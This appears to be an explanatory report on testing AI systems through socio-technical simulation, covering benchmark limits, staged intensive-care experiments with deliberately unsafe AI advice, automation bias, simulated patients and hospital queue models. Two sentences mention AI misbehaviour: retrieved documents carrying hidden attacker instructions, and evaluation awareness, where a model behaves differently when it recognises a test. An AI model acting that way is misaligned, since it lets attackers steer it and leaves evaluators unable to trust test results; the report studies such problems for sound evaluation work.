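# Socio-technical simulation of AI systems before deployment: what it adds to benchmarks and laboratory tests

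## What it means to simulate the setting around an AI system

In a socio-technical simulation, testers study an AI system before release by surrounding it with stand-ins for the people, workplaces, software and other AI systems it will meet in use, and observing what happens. A stand-in might be an actor playing a patient, a program that imitates a booking database, a language model writing a customer's messages, or a recording of an old conversation. The AI system being tested is normally the real one, often an unreleased version whose behaviour the developer wants to predict (the candidate model).

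Socio-technical simulation takes its name from the sociotechnical system, meaning people, organisations and technology that together produce an outcome. Suppose a city housing office, which is one such system, installs an AI assistant to answer tenants' questions about rent support. A test of the assistant alone covers only its answers, but whether a family gets the money it is entitled to also depends on what the tenant thinks to mention, whether the clerk who approves the claim has time to read it, and whether the assistant has access to the current rules.

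### What the usual tests hold fixed

A benchmark tests each model alone, on the same tasks and with the same scoring rule. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, point out that most benchmarks for generative AI are also "single-turn", meaning that the model answers each question once and that answer is scored. These tests don't include people who might reply to the answer, misread it or act on it.

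In a red-team exercise, people or programs play attackers and try to make the system produce something harmful. The inputs vary freely, but the testers decide in advance that the user's intention is hostile. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use, which is why Schwartz and colleagues pair red-teaming, to find failures, with field testing, to learn how far those failures extend in regular use. The exercise is also limited to attacks that the attackers can imagine. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, observe that people typically discover new ways for a system to fail once the wider public starts using it.

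In a laboratory test, real people use the AI system for a task that the experimenters have set. The experimenters keep the task, the screen and the surroundings constant so that they can trace a difference in outcome to one cause, such as a warning label. Weidinger and colleagues explain that a more contrived experiment isolates a mechanism better, but its findings are less certain to carry over to real use. Small samples can also miss weak effects that would matter across millions of users.

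### Harm between parts that work

Safety engineers have long known that accidents can happen even when no component fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies that experience to AI, treating safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how parts interact and cannot be determined by examining each part alone. On this view, a model's benchmark scores describe a component, so good scores are necessary but cannot establish that the whole system is safe. One of the paper's cases is Boeing's 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem new to the aircraft had already performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots were not told about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

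In a well-known case, a model that selected high-risk patients for extra care used past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model can predict costs accurately and still cause this harm, because the error lies in the health system's use of costs to judge medical need.

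*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes similar ways that failures can arise through the software and staff around language models. Giving a model documents to consult may make its answers more accurate, but it also exposes the model to any instructions an attacker has hidden in them. Requiring a human to approve each decision does little if the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to object. After months of satisfactory answers, staff can come to rely on the system more than its record on hard cases warrants, and so fail to check a rare bad answer. The paper synthesizes other people's findings and does not estimate how common such failures are.

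The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) dates the idea to 1949, when the Tavistock Institute in London was studying British pits whose output had failed to keep pace with mechanisation. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, reported that on one seam at his old colliery, small groups swapped tasks and shifts and largely ran themselves, with few accidents and high output. A later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, *Alternative Work Organizations*, compared two coal faces that used the same cutting technology. On one, 14 separately paid groups each did a single task. The cuttermen, whose pay depended on yards cut, left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers, who focused on tonnage, set roof supports with little thought for the men who had to move the conveyor next. A quarter of all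 time at the face went on extra work that one group had made for another. On the other face, a single team shared the tasks and the pay, and this extra work almost disappeared. Absence was 8.2 per cent of shifts, compared with 20 per cent on the first face. The team reached 95 per cent of the face's estimated potential, compared with 67 per cent, though poorer haulage explains part of that difference. Since the machinery was alike, Trist and his colleagues looked for the cause in the fit between the equipment and the way the men organised their work.

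The same reasoning can favour an AI system. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools, in a safety-critical workplace. An agent that makes mistakes may still catch the lapses of a tired operator. The paper therefore recommends measuring how much safer the agent makes the workplace, whereas a benchmark would grade the agent on its own and might reject it. Safety audits at this wider level, covering a whole system or organisation, are still uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

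### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, turned this way of thinking into a scheme for evaluating generative AI. It has three layers, which differ in what the evaluator examines:

- *Capability*: the AI system and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters.
- *Human interaction*: the people who use the system or see what it produces.
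- *Systemic impact*: the institutions, economy and natural environment that the system enters.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. The team surveyed the evaluations that existed in October 2023 and found them concentrated at the capability layer. The team's worked example is misinformation, which calls for different measurements at each layer.

At the capability layer, evaluators check a system's factual accuracy by comparing its statements with a reference source such as Wikipedia, or by running a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it learned from human writing. But factual accuracy is a poor guide to how likely an output is to mislead people. A generated video of a cat scuba-diving is false but harmless, because nobody believes it. The risk also depends on how credible an output looks and whether it concerns something people are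 about to act on, such as an election. Both are hard to score automatically. Critics have found, for example, that a common measure of image realism correlates poorly with human judgements of quality.

Whether an output deceives anyone depends on who sees it and where, so the human-interaction layer calls for experiments with people. Researchers ask participants to tell synthetic content from human-made content, or measure whether exposure changes their beliefs. Such experiments can also show that a safeguard backfires. When a platform labels some content as fake, even correctly, readers may put more trust in unlabelled content, including fakes the platform missed. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. It is known from earlier studies, and Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to test whether it also appears with generative AI.

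Systemic impact concerns public knowledge as a whole. Researchers can study it by tracking trust in the news media across a population, measuring how much synthetic content circulates, or comparing places with different access to an AI system. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the blast as real, and the US stock market briefly dropped. A test of the image generator alone could have measured how real the picture looked, but not how newsrooms and traders would react to it.

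Nobody can measure effects of this last kind until the system is in use, which is too late to inform its release. Weidinger and colleagues listed forecasts and simulations among the ways to anticipate them. But they wrote that evaluation at the human-interaction layer always needs human participants, and in 2023 they considered the methods for simulating participants too immature to support decisions about developing AI systems.

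### The argument over benchmarks

In 2026 several research groups quantified what safety benchmarks leave out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and called them "an inadequate basis for asserting deployment safety". By their count, which they offer as indicative, 81 per cent covered only known risks their designers had defined in advance, 79 per cent reduced safety to pass or fail, and 68 per cent used isolated single exchanges.

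A pass rate also doesn't show how often the tested situation occurs. To account for this, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real chatbot queries that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm requests and 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic ones. These rates are similar, but the model failed to refuse hateful or toxic requests about twice as often, and such requests were nearly three times as common in the real conversations they used. The expected number of failures per million queries is therefore about six times as high for hateful or toxic requests as for self-harm requests.

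Benchmarks that appear to measure the same thing can also disagree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks that draw their categories of harm from AI providers' usage policies, and split each into its questions and its scorer (the model that judges the answers, with its marking instructions). They collected answers from 13 open models and marked every set of answers with every scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97 per cent of the answers to its own benchmark's questions unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated about 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe. The models' rankings were more stable than their scores, at least at the top and bottom. In the middle, one model tuned for finance ranged over nine places depending on the combination of questions and scorer.

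*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they evaluated their companies' systems with red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One developer had posted a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and never learned whether anyone used it. Five interviews are weak evidence about an industry, but the paper also cites an earlier study in which practitioners who might use benchmarks often judged them insufficient for making decisions.

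A developer can rerun a benchmark every week while training a model, for little more than the price of computing time. The benchmark should give the same result each time it is run on an unchanged model. Outsiders can also compare rival companies, because all of them face the same tasks. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues valued this as a way to hold companies to account by a measure that the companies had not designed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares benchmarks with psychological and educational tests, and argues that scores can support substantial scientific conclusions under conditions that it specifies.

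There is also evidence that models keep their ranking when the test set changes. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving AI systems tests made for humans, summarises the researcher Hardt's defence of benchmarking, which rests partly on this point. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order did not. The critique adds that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data.

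Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results support this defence for models that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, but not for similar models in the middle, where a buyer most needs help. Most of the criticism concerns what can be claimed from a good score. Yu and colleagues agree that benchmarks are useful for revealing vulnerabilities. A bad result can be reason enough to hold a model back, but a good result does not show what will happen in the housing office.

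### What a simulation replaces, and with what

A simulation's designers decide which parts of the setting to keep and which to replace. Real staff may work with a real AI system on invented cases, or software may replace everything around the AI system. The table lists the main options, using the housing office as the example.

| Part of the setting | Possible stand-ins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Actors with a brief; recorded conversations; a language model or other program, known as a simulated user | A language model plays a tenant who forgets to mention a lodger |
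| Staff and procedures | Actors; rules written into a program | A program sends each claim to the clerk with the shortest queue |
| Tools and data | Imitation software; invented or copied records; a language model that makes up a tool's replies | A claims database full of fictional families |
| Other AI agents | Further AI models; scripted programs | A landlord's agent that disputes claims |
| A whole population | Many figures that follow simple rules; many language models, each with its own profile | Tenants across the city who tell one another which answers get a claim approved |

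Each material has its own drawbacks. Actors react as people do, but they have to be paid and they know that their own rent is not at stake. Rules take little computing power to run, and anyone can inspect them. A rule-driven clerk can do only what the programmer wrote down, although hundreds of such clerks and tenants together may produce something nobody planned, such as a queue that never clears. A language model can improvise in everyday language for as long as the testers like, but they have to measure how closely its replies resemble a tenant's. A recording preserves what a real person did, but it contains no reply to a question that the new assistant asks and the old one never did.

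### Between a benchmark and a field trial

In a field trial, a hospital, company or public office uses the system in its real work, on a limited scale and under close observation. Schwartz and colleagues sort tests with three terms borrowed from biology: *in silico* for tests inside a computer, *in vitro* for laboratory experiments and *in situ* for observation in the natural setting. Benchmarks are in silico and field trials are in situ. A simulation made entirely of software is also in silico, while one with actors or real staff is closer to a laboratory experiment. Both kinds of simulation are meant to help developers learn about questions that are normally left to a field trial. For example, a benchmark can measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but Schwartz and colleagues assign the question of whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work to studies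 of real-world results.

Simulation usually costs more than asking a system isolated questions and less than a field trial, but the cost varies widely. Tenants simulated in software can file claims all night, whereas a staged office with actors needs rooms, scripts and a timetable. A field trial needs a willing organisation and enough time for effects to appear. Realism increases in the same order, from isolated questions to a simulated office to a real one.

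A simulation gives testers more control than a field trial does. They can replay a simulated Monday morning with two clerks instead of three and keep everything else the same, which is impossible in a real office. They can also stage a rare event, such as a database failure on the day that rents go up, without waiting years for one. In a field trial, the same failure would come without warning, alongside whatever else changed that week.

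The plainest difference between a simulation and a pilot is the risk to people. A realistic pilot requires some deployment, and Weidinger and colleagues note that this raises its own safety concerns. If the assistant gives wrong advice in a pilot, a family may miss a rent payment. In a simulation the family is fictional, and the mistake has no effect outside the test as long as the testers have disconnected the system from live services.

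### Terms for judging a simulation

*Fidelity* is how closely a stand-in matches the real thing in the respects that matter for the question. For a test of written advice, a simulated tenant needs no face or voice but should leave out the facts that real tenants leave out. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between what happens in the simulation and in reality. If one simulated tenant in twenty abandons a claim halfway and one real tenant in four does, the gap in the abandonment rate is 20 percentage points. The AI system can also contribute to the gap, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

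*Verification* means checking that a simulation does what its designers intended, for example that the imitation database rejects a duplicate claim as specified. *Validation* means checking its results against observations of the real system, for example by comparing the simulated queues with those that the office recorded last winter. A simulation can pass verification and fail validation if it matches its design but the design doesn't resemble the real office. How much checking is enough depends on the decision at stake, and engineers have formal credibility standards for determining this. People who build products use the two words in a related sense. Kroll and colleagues define verification as the question "did we build the system right" and validation as "did we build the right system?"

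A forecast's *calibration* is how closely its predicted frequencies match those later observed. If a simulation predicts that the assistant will quote an outdated rule in 2 per cent of conversations, and it does so in 2 per cent of the conversations logged after launch, the forecast was well calibrated for that error. A simulation can reveal an error without predicting its frequency correctly, because simulated tenants may ask the question that triggers it far more or far less often than real ones do.

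*External validity* is whether a result holds outside the conditions in which the testers obtained it. A simulation that matched last winter's queues in one city may mislead an office in another, where most tenants speak a different language. Field trials can also lack external validity. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a small pilot can show effects that disappear once everyone adopts the technology and adjusts to it.

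## Clinicians and an AI adviser in a staged intensive care unit

An AI system's drug dose recommendation usually affects a hospital patient only if a doctor acts on it. Testers can score thousands of recommendations against old patient records, but those records don't show how a doctor would have responded to the advice. For example, an alert system for acute kidney injury did well on past data, but patients' outcomes worsened once it was in use. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) cite that case in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* as a reason for staging part of an intensive care unit, where they could watch real doctors receive good and bad advice with no patient at risk.

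The researchers chose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill. Nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, so a benchmark for this task would have no reliable answer key.

### The room and its six patients

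The team recruited 38 doctors with recent experience of intensive care, about half of whom had worked in it for less than five years. In a simulation suite at Imperial College London, each doctor did a ward round of six patients, represented by a mannequin that the doctor could examine. The bedside had a monitor with working alarms, a paper chart of observations and blood results, and a handover note. The same member of the research team always played the nurse and gave only standard answers. A large screen showed the AI's advice.

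The cases were common, such as pneumonia, COVID and an infected heart valve. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior). The doctor then saw the AI's doses, with four kinds of explanation, and answered the same questions again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This separated ordinary disagreement from a belief that the patient was in danger.

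The AI was also simulated, with the researchers writing all its recommendations themselves so that they could control when the advice was wrong. They revealed this only afterwards. They had told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

"Unsafe" advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. In one case, the AI recommended a very large increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already raised. The team tested the cases on other intensive care doctors, who agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93 per cent of the time, according to a companion paper by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Each doctor received safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two. The advice for the first patient was always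 safe, to give the doctors some reason to trust the system.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had decided whether to stop the dose.

### What happened to the unsafe doses

The doctors would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe doses, leaving about 13 of the 76 running. They would also have stopped 29 per cent of the safe ones. In their summary, Festor and colleagues give 92 per cent for unsafe doses because they add the cases in which a doctor asked for a senior opinion. They assume that the senior would most likely have rejected the dose, but no senior was present. Doctors with at least five years' experience stopped 83 per cent of unsafe doses on their own judgement, so a second opinion would probably catch many of the remaining errors but not all.

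Unsafe advice did prompt doctors to seek help more often. They wanted another opinion in 40 per cent of cases before seeing the AI's doses, and in 57 per cent after seeing unsafe ones. Junior doctors asked for help 70 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for seniors. If asking for help counts as catching unsafe advice, juniors did about as well as seniors. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only if they can consult a senior colleague.

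The doctors changed their own prescription in 46 per cent of cases after seeing the advice. Fluid doses shifted by an average of 80 millilitres an hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice. Noradrenaline doses shifted less after safe advice (0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute) than after unsafe advice (0.08). These averages are hard to compare because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors would normally give. The team therefore calculated how far each doctor moved towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between their original dose and the recommended one. A doctor who planned to give 100 millilitres, saw a recommendation of 200 and settled on 150 would score one half. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor could thus refuse to let an unsafe dose run and still move their own prescription towards it. The doctors who moved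 furthest towards the advice tended to be those who asked for help.

The nurse persuaded two of the 38 doctors, both junior, to accept an unsafe dose that they had just decided to stop. With so few doctors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 18 per cent. But a test of the AI by itself, or of one doctor alone with the AI, could not have revealed that harm can happen this way.

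### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for only 19 of them. Six of those were senior, although seniors made up more than half of the full group. On average, the 19 doctors' eyes came to rest on the AI screen about 960 times in unsafe cases and 700 times in safe ones. Nearly all the difference came from looking at the recommended dose. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice, which they might have done if they were trying to work out what had gone wrong.

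Designers often propose explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who can see the AI's reasons will notice when they are bad. The four explanations on the screen covered the measurements that counted most, the past patients who most influenced the system, the predicted change in the risk of death, and how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. Each attracted slightly more looks in unsafe cases than in safe ones, an average of 94 against 75, but Nagendran and colleagues had too few doctors to distinguish this from chance. They also used the same explanations for a patient whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so a doctor could not have spotted a bad dose by its weaker explanation. The study is therefore weak evidence against explanations in general.

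The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how often they had looked at it. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the explanations were working as intended.

### What needs a team in the room

Some of these results could have come from an online survey, since a doctor at home can read a chart, choose a dose and reject a suggestion. Measuring the nurse's influence, however, requires someone to play the nurse, and collecting the gaze data requires a patient, a chart and a screen that compete for attention. A survey could partly measure requests for help, because the London doctors only had to state that they wanted a senior opinion, which is easier than waking a consultant at night.

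An AI system's effect on a busy team's workload is also hard to study on paper. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 12 specialists in childhood diabetes led the treatment of a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which acids build up in the blood. Each used a chatbot built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with the latest treatment guidelines and a calculator added. The chatbot could reproduce the guidelines correctly, so it might well have passed a knowledge test. But in interviews afterwards, the specialists said it had added to their workload. They had to give it precise, timed measurements, then filter and check its long answers, when they had the least attention to spare. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated its novelty at +1.4 and its efficiency at −1.2.

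All 12 specialists had worked on Italy's own guidelines for the condition, so they needed the chatbot less than almost anyone. The paper reports no treatment errors and no comparison with teams working without the chatbot. It documents a problem with the arrangement, in which people had to give the AI data during a crisis. A newer model that read the measurements directly from the monitors might avoid that problem, but it would need its own test.

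### The same decisions on paper

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied 228 critical care physicians in the United States, using written case descriptions on a website instead of a staged room, which can accommodate few doctors. Half of the participants finished in 18 minutes or less. This time the AI was real. It compared each patient with the 100 most similar cases in a hospital database and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

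The team first tested the AI alone, on the records of 6,928 past patients. They estimated that, overall, following its recommendations would have produced better results than the doctors' actual decisions. That advantage shrank significantly, and may have disappeared, in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The experiment used six complex cases based on real patients. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it received their top rating.

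Each doctor saw one of three types of advice and decided one randomly chosen case without advice. The team also estimated how often the doctors' choices would have been optimal if they had always followed the advice.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
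| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |

Judging the AI by its recommendations alone assumes that doctors always follow them. For the single recommendation, that assumption would have understated the share of optimal choices, which was 56.3 per cent, by more than 24 percentage points. That share doesn't establish that the advice helped, because doctors without advice made optimal choices 47.1 per cent of the time and the difference could be due to chance. The only significant difference was between giving a single recommendation and listing options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to protect doctors' own reasoning.

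Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, to understand how doctors had coped with poor recommendations. When the single recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a treatment next to it on the grid, and these neighbours were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. A typical adjustment was to accept the AI's fluid plan and change the vasopressors. Several doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case.

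Some doctors also copied the AI's advice. Doctors shown a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unaided doctors. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. The London doctors had usually recognised extreme doses, but a real model's mistakes are often less obvious, and the American doctors seem to have been less able to tell when copying was unwise.

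### A patient played by a language model

In a consultation, the doctor has to ask for the facts that a written case provides all at once, and an AI assistant that listens in can only work with what the patient has been asked. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested such an assistant with simulated patients. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid region held 260 spoken consultations over the internet with GPT-4o, another older OpenAI model, which played patients from written case descriptions. In 140 of them, chosen at random, a commercial assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask.

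The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, their lists included the correct one 74.6 per cent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. Consultations took about 11 per cent longer with the assistant.

The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the other 120 consultations, hidden from the doctors, to measure how often doctors made the same mistakes without seeing its suggestions. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8 per cent of the doctors who saw it submitted a matching first diagnosis, but so did 38.8 per cent of those who didn't. Much of the apparent over-reliance may therefore have been errors the doctors would have made anyway. The remaining 17-point difference could have been due to chance.

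Cusacovich and colleagues also checked the transcripts for lapses by the simulated patient, such as giving away the diagnosis or being too helpful, and flagged 16 of the 260 consultations. Leaving these out barely changed the result. They verified the simulated patient but did not validate it, because they did not compare its answers with those of real patients. How well simulated patients predict what lay people do is a separate problem.

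The gain of 12 points probably overstates what the assistant would add in an ordinary doctor's surgery, because the researchers picked difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up. In an exploratory analysis, the assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, while doctors did slightly worse with it in the easiest quarter. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is listed among the authors' affiliations.

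### Over-reliance and attempts to correct it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Experiments with deliberate errors measure it most directly. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced.

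Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half.

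*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a remedy, in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating. The traffic light and rating were based on the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, although the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

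The traffic light's value in practice depends on whether the other models detect the error. They may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted. But when a language model makes a mistake by itself, the others may make the same one, and the light could turn green for a wrong answer. A test with natural errors would show how much of the gain remains.

### What a staged hour leaves out

Everyone in these experiments knew that no real patient was at risk. Some doctors may take less care with a mannequin, while others may be more alert than usual because researchers are watching. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, a 2026 simulation of AI note-taking during handovers to intensive care, trainees changed how they spoke when they knew the technology was recording them. The London doctors wore camera glasses connected to a laptop in a rucksack,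 and had heard in advance that the AI was unproven on new patients.

Unannounced drills in a working hospital can reduce this problem, but they involve real patients. *IN SITU*, a study of 18 simulations in an emergency department, compared announced drills with five unannounced ones. More patients left without being seen after the unannounced drills, and staff preferred to have notice.

The experiments also deliberately included errors far more often than a tool bought by a hospital should make them. A third of the advice in London was dangerous, and half of the recommendations given to one group in Pakistan were wrong. A doctor who has just seen an absurd dose is likely to check the next one carefully, but has much less reason to when only one dose in a thousand is bad. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme definition of "unsafe" may have made the advice easier to reject,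 and their doctors were under no time pressure. For these reasons, 83 per cent is probably closer to a best case than to a forecast of what doctors would do on a ward. However, the simulation left out other people who might intervene on a real ward, such as a pharmacist or the next shift.

Small samples also make it hard to generalise. The London study drew its 38 doctors from volunteers and one local hospital trust, and the Madrid study had 13. More cases per doctor would improve the estimate for those doctors but give little information about colleagues with different training.

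None of the sessions lasted long enough for habits to form. The London doctors spent about an hour in the study and made one round of decisions for each patient, so they never saw how a patient responded to a dose and could not adjust it. An hour is also too short for the slide into reliance that Kasneci and Kasneci describe, which follows months of satisfactory answers. The AI system can change too. The accuracy of one tool for predicting hospital admissions fell from 83 to 74 per cent in real use, according to Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*.

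None of these studies compared its participants with the same doctors using the same tool on real patients, so the size of the sim-to-real gap is unknown. The results are most useful for finding ways advice can go wrong, such as when a nurse is persuasive or a chatbot takes up a team's attention, and for comparing designs under identical conditions.

### How rarely it is done

Saleem and colleagues reviewed AI tools for emergency departments and found 20 studies with evidence about evaluation. Only one used simulation before deployment. That study, of a tool for predicting aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), gave written cases to 14 doctors in Japan and had no staged room. The doctors still raised concerns about too many alerts and disruption to their work, which the tool's good accuracy score had not revealed. Eight of the 20 studies tested a tool live or on new patients,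 and seven relied only on past data. The review covers English-language papers up to February 2025, so it would miss later rehearsals and any that hospitals never published.

Hospitals do rehearse other kinds of change. *Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats* describes six four-hour simulations held before a neonatal intensive care unit moved to a new building. The 108 staff and 24 parents who took part found 89 hidden threats to safety. For example, some portable devices did not receive alarms, and the open doors of a birthing room blocked the way to the room where staff stabilise newborn babies. The hospital resolved 76 per cent of the problems before the move. A similar rehearsal for an AI adviser could show where its alerts go and who is free to answer them, although software models of staff and queues are better for estimating how often nobody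 would be free.

Monzani and colleagues want regulators and health systems to consider requiring simulation before AI is used in high-stakes clinical roles. The neonatal rehearsals took 24 hours of sessions. The first was ten weeks before the move, which left time to act on what the staff found.

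## A hospital's staff and queues modelled in software

The doctors in the London simulation treated one patient at a time. On a working ward, an AI system's alert has to wait until somebody is free, which may be too late for the patient. Testers can estimate how often this would happen by modelling the ward in software, with past or invented patients and with written rules in place of staff.

The usual method is discrete-event simulation. The program keeps a list of upcoming events, such as a patient's arrival or the end of a nurse's task, and jumps from each event to the next. When a patient arrives, the AI model scores their risk, and a score above a set threshold adds an alert to a queue. When a nurse becomes free, the program assigns them the next alert and picks a plausible length for the check, say 14 minutes. The nurse can do nothing else during that time. The patient's outcome depends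 partly on how long they waited. The program simulates many such days with different random draws, because any single day might be unusually quiet.

Researchers normally get the AI model's scores by running it on the records of past patients. They take most of the other inputs from hospital data. For example, *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* (2026) uses arrival patterns, treatment times, staff schedules and the number of beds on the wards to test a model that predicts crowding. When a hospital has no data on something, such as how often doctors will read a new alert, researchers rely on published studies or ask staff.

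### An invented hospital with 27 alerts

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has 200 patients, of whom 10 are deteriorating. Its AI model flags 80 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 190, which makes 8 true alerts and 19 false ones. Staff have time to check 12 of the 27 alerts during a shift, and they take them in random order. On average they reach 8 × 12/27, or about 3.6, of the 10 deteriorating patients. A test of the model alone would measure a sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients it flags) of 80 per cent, but staff would reach only about 36 per cent of them on average. In roughly one shift in five, staff would reach no more than two of the 10.

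The hospital could rank the alerts by risk, add staff or raise the threshold so that the model flags fewer patients.

| Change | Alerts | Checks available | Deteriorating patients reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Alerts ranked perfectly by risk | 27 | 12 | 8 |
| Staff for six more checks | 27 | 18 | 5.3 |
| Higher threshold: model flags 60% of deteriorating patients and 3% of others | about 12 | 12 | 6 |
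| Much higher threshold: 40% and 1% | about 6 | 12 | 4 |

A real ranking would fall between random and perfect. Each extra check reaches only about 0.3 more deteriorating patients, because most alerts are false. The higher threshold lowers the model's sensitivity, but staff reach more of the patients who need them. If the hospital raises the threshold too far, half the available checks go unused.

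This arithmetic treats the shift as a single batch of alerts. A simulation adds timing, so it can show what happens when six alerts arrive within ten minutes, or when staff reach a patient five hours late. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a real case at NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system where sepsis alerts go to a physician assistant who can check a limited number of patients per shift. In the model, the assistant also monitors patients already under treatment, which leaves less time for new alerts.

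### Care planning at Stanford

Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated a plan to offer advance care planning to more patients at Stanford Hospital. In advance care planning, patients discuss the treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. A model trained on past admissions would flag patients likely to die within a year. To test the model, a palliative care nurse reviewed patients' charts without seeing its predictions. The nurse would not have been surprised if 29 per cent of the 178 patients in the analysis had died within a year, and the researchers counted these patients as suitable for a conversation. The model's AUROC, a standard measure for such models, was 0.86, which means it would rank a suitable patient above an unsuitable one 86 per cent of the time.

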